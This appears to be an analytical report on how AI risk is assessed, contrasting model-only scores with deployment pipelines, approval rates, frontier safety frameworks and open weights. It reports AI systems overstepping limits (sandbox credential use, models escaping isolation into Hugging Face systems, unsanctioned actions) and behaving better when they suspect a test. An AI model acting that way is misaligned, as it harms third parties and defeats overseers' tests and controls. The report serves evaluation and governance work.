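Removing the check more than tripled the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol. It made little difference for the Claude models, which resisted almost every attack without it. The comparison between companies calls for some caution, because Anthropic commissioned the test and it excluded the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the check is more useful here, because only the permission mode changed.

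Companies also sell one model with different permissions as separate products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an older model answers when Fable blocks a request in these fields. A risk score for the model alone would be the same for both products, although a would-be hacker could do much more with Mythos.

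Some published tests measure something between the model alone and the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how the model behaved in coding and computer-use settings without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. This is a sensible way to find out what happens if the safeguards fail, but the results are not failure rates for the product that customers use.

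### One lasting deletion a day

Suppose a company's agent does 10,000 tasks a day and attempts a harmful deletion in 1 of every 1,000, or 10 times a day. Employees have to approve each command, and they stop six of these attempts, so four deletions go ahead. Backups reverse three of the four, which leaves one lasting loss a day.

$$10{,}000\times 0.001\times(1-0.60)\times(1-0.75)=1$$

Only the 0.001 is a property of the model. If the company stopped asking for approval, it would have 2.5 lasting losses a day, and if it also stopped keeping backups, it would have 10. A test of the model would give 0.001 in every case.

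The multiplication assumes that backups work as well for the deletions employees miss as for the ones they catch, which may be too optimistic. Employees are more likely to stop a command that erases a whole database than one that removes a few rows, and they may not notice the missing rows until the company has overwritten the backup. If backups reversed only two of the four deletions, the company would have two lasting losses a day. An agent with permission to delete the backups could cause more lasting losses.

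### How often people stop a dangerous command

The 60 percent is also generous. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests; it earlier reported 93 percent. These rates are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem, because most requests are probably safe. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. As with clinicians, a real test of vigilance requires planting some dangerous requests.

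In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

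| Check on each command | Harmful attempts stopped | Lasting losses per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.5 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 2.4 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 2.2 |
| Employees in the original example | 60% | 1.0 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.3 |

When reviewers are tired, requiring their approval prevents about one lasting loss every eight days. To get back to one loss a day without improving the review, the developer would have to lower the model's rate of harmful attempts from 10 to about 4 per 10,000 tasks. A risk assessment that counted approval as a strong safeguard would greatly overestimate how many losses it prevents.

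The testers may have been less careful than real users because they worked in a test environment, where a wrong approval could not destroy their own code, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. But real users would have to be more than four times as vigilant to reach 60 percent, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

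Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker because users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

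Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little in the experiment. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent instead of 89.0. People might add more if the agent asked them less often. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time, which suggests that they think about requests that seem to need a decision. A company could ask for approval only when an agent is about to delete something that isn't backed up.

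People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting can save a long task that is going badly, but a deletion may finish before anyone can stop it.

### What a sandbox rate measures

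The example also assumes the model's rate of 1 in 1,000 is known, but developers have to estimate such rates from tests. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. According to Pogorelec's article, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

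The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this environment. The 3.1 percent rate does not carry over to ordinary tasks, because most of them give the model no opportunity to overstep its limits. If 1 in 1,000 real tasks did, 10,000 tasks a day would produce about 0.3 incidents with Mythos 5.2 and 4 with Mythos 5. If 1 in 10 did, there would be about 31 incidents with Mythos 5.2 and 390 with Mythos 5. How often these opportunities arise depends on how carefully the customer has set up its systems, so testing the model cannot measure it.

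A model can also behave differently in another environment. In AISI's cyber test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of runs. That figure and the 39 percent measure different things, so an assessor has no reason to treat either as the model's "true" rate.

### When the model suspects a test

Even a customer whose systems closely resembled Anthropic's sandbox couldn't rely on the 3.1 percent figure, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

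Suppose the same share applied to 1,000 sandbox scenarios with a violation rate of 3.1 percent, or 31 violations. The model would have suspected a test in 960 scenarios and not in the other 40. Anywhere from none to all of the violations could have happened in those 40, so the violation rate when the model does not suspect a test could be anything from 0 to 78 percent. That rate matters most if the model seldom suspects a test in real use. More scenarios of the same kind would hardly help, since the model would suspect a test in nearly all of them too.

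A model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily act on it. Anthropic's audits use a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if signs of test awareness inside the model are connected to a choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts met this measure for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Nobody can adjust the 3.1 percent figure without that information.

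In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that tests can make the newer model look safer than it is.

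*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found the opposite error. It compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

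The two findings are compatible, because the line added to Fable's task mentioned agents' behaviour and so revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. A model that infers the purpose correctly may behave unusually well, while one that infers it wrongly may fail the test even though it would behave acceptably in real work. As with simulated users, no fixed correction would solve this.

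More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI simulates a new model's deployment before release, using real conversations with identifying details removed. This is harder for an agent because once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the recorded files and replies no longer match, and the tester has to simulate what would have happened next. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has also started to track the gap between test results and real use directly, which requires evidence from the tools and permissions that customers actually have.

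## Frontier safety rules: scoring the model or its deployment

The EU and frontier AI companies have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards. These rules can set limits on what a model can do, what it does in a particular deployment, or how much harm remains likely with safeguards in place. Most current rules use capability to decide when a model needs safeguards, and remaining risk to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

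### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. The code's safety and security chapter covers severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

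The chapter lists several sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding security flaws. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving users. Affordances are what its situation allows it to do, such as using tools or controlling equipment. Providers should also consider the level of human oversight, the number of users and how many people might want to misuse the model. This list covers most of the action pipeline.

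Providers must define risk levels in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also use its propensities or estimates of risk. They may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests are inaccurate or safeguards fail. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

Capability also determines which companies have these duties. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the chapter's drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter would not apply to a much weaker model connected to the controls of a chemical plant, although other parts of the Act might.

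### The companies' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When judging the safeguards, OpenAI considers how likely severe harm is in the context of deployment.

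Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also starts from capability, defining "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets "capability or usage" thresholds. Those for chemical and biological weapons concern how much a model could help someone make such weapons. The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, also depends on how people use the model. A model reaches it only if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage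 that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could be below this threshold when it answers customers' questions and above it when it helps train its successor. A fourth threshold covers automated AI research. One way to reach this threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains, so it can depend on the whole research effort as well as on any one model.

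An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were well below the thresholds or it had the required safeguards. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess the absolute risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. Remaining risk is closer than capability level to what the public cares about, but outsiders can check whether a company installed a required safeguard more easily than they can check its estimate of catastrophic risk.

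| | What the threshold measures | What decides whether to go ahead | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Capabilities; optionally propensities or risk estimates | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Material changes to the model, its tools or its use; serious incidents; otherwise every six months for the most capable models |
| OpenAI | Capabilities | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | New frontier models; significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one |
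| Google DeepMind | Capabilities | Whether the safety case is convincing | Regular early-warning tests |
| Anthropic | Capabilities, and in some cases use or the pace of research | Whether benefits justify the remaining risk | Every three to six months; a much more capable public model; an internal model that poses much higher risk |

The policies differ most in how they treat a new tool. If a company lets a model already on the market make payments, and this materially changes what the model can do, the EU code requires a new assessment before customers get the feature. Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis of a public model only if that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Under that policy, the first Risk Report to cover the payment feature might therefore come up to six months later.

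### Why the surroundings matter

In 2026, during tests of their cyberattack skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An assessment limited to the product that customers use would have missed this danger.

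Much of OpenAI's response concerned the environment in which its models run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation from the internet, fewer standing permissions and broader monitoring. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and extended its work on training models to behave as intended. If the isolation works, a model with the same skills is now less likely to reach another company's systems.

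Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For the newer Astra model, it monitors every use with tools. These requirements depend on both a model's capability and its access to tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activities it covers.

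OpenAI's capability ratings also assume a particular setup around the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, but only "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore describes what Astra could do in a favourable pipeline.

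OpenAI plans to revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. Other organisations' frameworks need more revision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that most existing frameworks focus on loss of control that starts with a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to deceive. The Hugging Face incident also involved a failure of isolation, which a test of the model's honesty would not have revealed.

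### When a safeguard deserves credit

If safeguards are allowed to lower a model's risk score, someone has to test them. Under the EU code, the more a decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test that safeguard. The tests must include attempts to defeat it, such as prompts that trick the model or further training that removes its refusals.

It is less clear how well a safeguard has to perform. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes this complaint about OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Suppose testers try 300 attacks on a filter and all of them fail. They can be 95 percent confident that the success rate for such attacks is below about 1 percent. If users later make 10,000 similar attempts, up to about 100 could still succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works,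 so their success rate could be higher.

The same critique argues that misuse is less worrying when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, but much weaker for a biological attack, where the first serious misuse could itself be catastrophic.

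### The case for scoring the model alone

A developer can't know every pipeline before release, because users build their own. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that run continuously, each on its own computer. Users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do without asking, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Twenty optional apps allow more than a million combinations. OpenAI can test the separate check that dots go through before they act, but not every combination.

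A developer that can choose the pipeline may choose one that makes its model look safe. For example, it could test an agent that needs approval for every command, even though most customers will turn approval off. Makers of medical software can do something similar by describing a risk score as background information. A capability threshold prevents this, because describing a careful customer does not reduce what the model can do. The developer could still get a low score by testing badly, so the EU code requires providers to test with state-of-the-art methods and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited cases, mainly when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

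Capability also matters before deployment, because someone could steal the model or the model could cause damage during training. OpenAI addresses these risks by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development. The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to argue that this requirement is excessive.

### Open weights and the Moonshot example

When a company publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its control over the pipeline, because its filters, monitoring and account bans work only on its own servers. Users can run the model without them and train it to stop refusing requests. A risk score that assumes the company's own safeguards is therefore a poor measure of how an open model could be misused. The EU code accounts for this by requiring safeguards that suit the way a company releases its model, and it lists holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

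The developer can instead build a safeguard into the model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) says the weights became public on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports the effect on a hacking test.

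| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, so the safeguard only slightly slowed the spread of hacking skills. The removal probably also made the model less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find flaws in their own systems.

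This kind of safeguard stays with the model wherever somebody runs it, and a capability test can detect it. But an attacker could train the model on the missing material or let it look the material up with a search tool. Testing only the published version would miss both possibilities. A better test would have skilled people try to restore the lost ability and report how far they got and how much time and money they spent. The safeguard would offer little protection if an afternoon of training brought the score back to 90 percent, but it would at least hinder small groups if that took months and a large budget.

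### Reporting several conditions

A developer can publish separate scores for the model and its deployment. The two hypothetical models below show why this is useful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests fulfilled without safeguards | 80% | 1% |
| Share of those that safeguards block | 99% | 0% |
| Dangerous requests fulfilled in the product | 0.8% | 1% |

In normal use, model A looks slightly safer than model B. But if somebody steals the weights or gets around the filter, model A fulfils 80 times as many dangerous requests as model B. Reporting only the last row would leave out this difference, and reporting only the first row would leave out the benefit of the company's filter.

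Developers should report test results under two conditions. The first is the strongest plausible pipeline, with safeguards off and the best available tools. This result is relevant if the model is stolen or openly released, or if its safeguards fail. The second is the intended deployment, with the safeguards, tools and approval steps that customers will have. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever tools or permissions change significantly.

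The EU code already contains most of this compromise. Providers must test a model at the skill level of likely attackers and in its expected use, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Expected use includes the integrations providers plan. It also includes integrations they know people have built around similar models, unless they can rule out similar use. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, providers must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model at its full abilities. They must also name foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. A useful condition would be specific, such as "if the agent can send money without approval".

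Testing the strongest pipeline is itself dangerous. Both the Hugging Face incident and the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 happened during tests with safeguards reduced or switched off, so these tests need better isolation than ordinary use does. The tests are also slow. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, and trials of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory take far longer. Companies will therefore have to rely on quick automated tests for small changes.

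The code requires an update after "material" changes, so someone also has to decide which changes are material. Small changes can add up. If a company makes ten changes and each raises the risk by 10 percent, the total risk is 2.6 times as high, although no single change may have seemed material. Comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment would avoid this problem. The code does something similar for new models. They can skip outside testing if they are no riskier than an older model, but generally only if the older model had a full assessment.

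Customers can change a pipeline without telling the developer. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products with them, and users each to secure the systems they control. This is sensible because a business that lets an agent make payments is in the best position to test that permission. The proposal would also suit OpenAI, which would share the burden with its customers. But a small business has no way to discover a hidden flaw in a frontier model. The developer's results for the strongest pipeline would give it a starting point for its own assessment.

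### Two ways to study real use

Two proposals from March 2026 are meant to help organisations assess their own deployments. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for deciding what to measure before choosing any tests. A team interviews staff, reads policies and incident logs, and maps how people do the work. It then writes a "context brief" that records who is affected, who makes each decision, how the AI system might influence them and what evidence is missing.

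The brief's example is a hypothetical rail operator that uses AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The brief warns that recruiters under time pressure may trust the top of the list by default. It raises questions that testing the ranking model alone could not answer: how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether anybody records the overrides, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

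*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) presents FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University. FRAME aims to have thousands of people use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks, and to run scripted chatbot sessions through the same tasks. The software logs whether people use the system, ignore it or override its advice, and participants describe where they got confused or gave up. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much the outcome depends on the users. The British experiment on medical advice found a large difference of this kind.

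| | Context specification | FRAME |
|---|---|---|
| What an organisation gets | A list of what to measure in its own workplace, and why | Measurements of how people use a system in simulated tasks |
| Main cost | Staff time and people skilled in interviewing and measurement | Large panels of participants, which sponsors pay for |
| What it leaves uncovered | The measurements themselves | Real workplaces, with their deadlines and consequences |

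The proposals fit together well, since a context brief could determine which tasks a FRAME panel tries. Reva Schwartz is an author of both papers, and the work on context specification was part of FRAME. Neither paper reports results from a real deployment, so it is too early to say whether either method improves decisions. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the necessary skills and that their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. The method also includes interviews because a brief that relies on an official process map could miss the shortcuts staff take.

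FRAME spreads the cost of its panels across many sponsors, who can pose questions but do not control the methods or publication. It protects companies' data by recreating their work in a test environment instead of observing it directly. Schwartz and Waters have not settled the exact formulas for its measures, so buyers cannot yet use them to compare products.

Neither method is suited to rare catastrophes. Like the laboratory trial of novices, even a large panel would probably miss the very few users who would cause serious harm, and someone planning an attack would be unlikely to attempt it in a study. For those risks, developers still need capability tests with safeguards off and determined attempts to break the safeguards. The frontier frameworks are designed for catastrophes, so they would not detect a recruiter who wrongly rejects good applicants because of a ranking. A company worried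 about that could start with a context brief and its own records of overrides, and pay for a panel only if those leave important questions unanswered.
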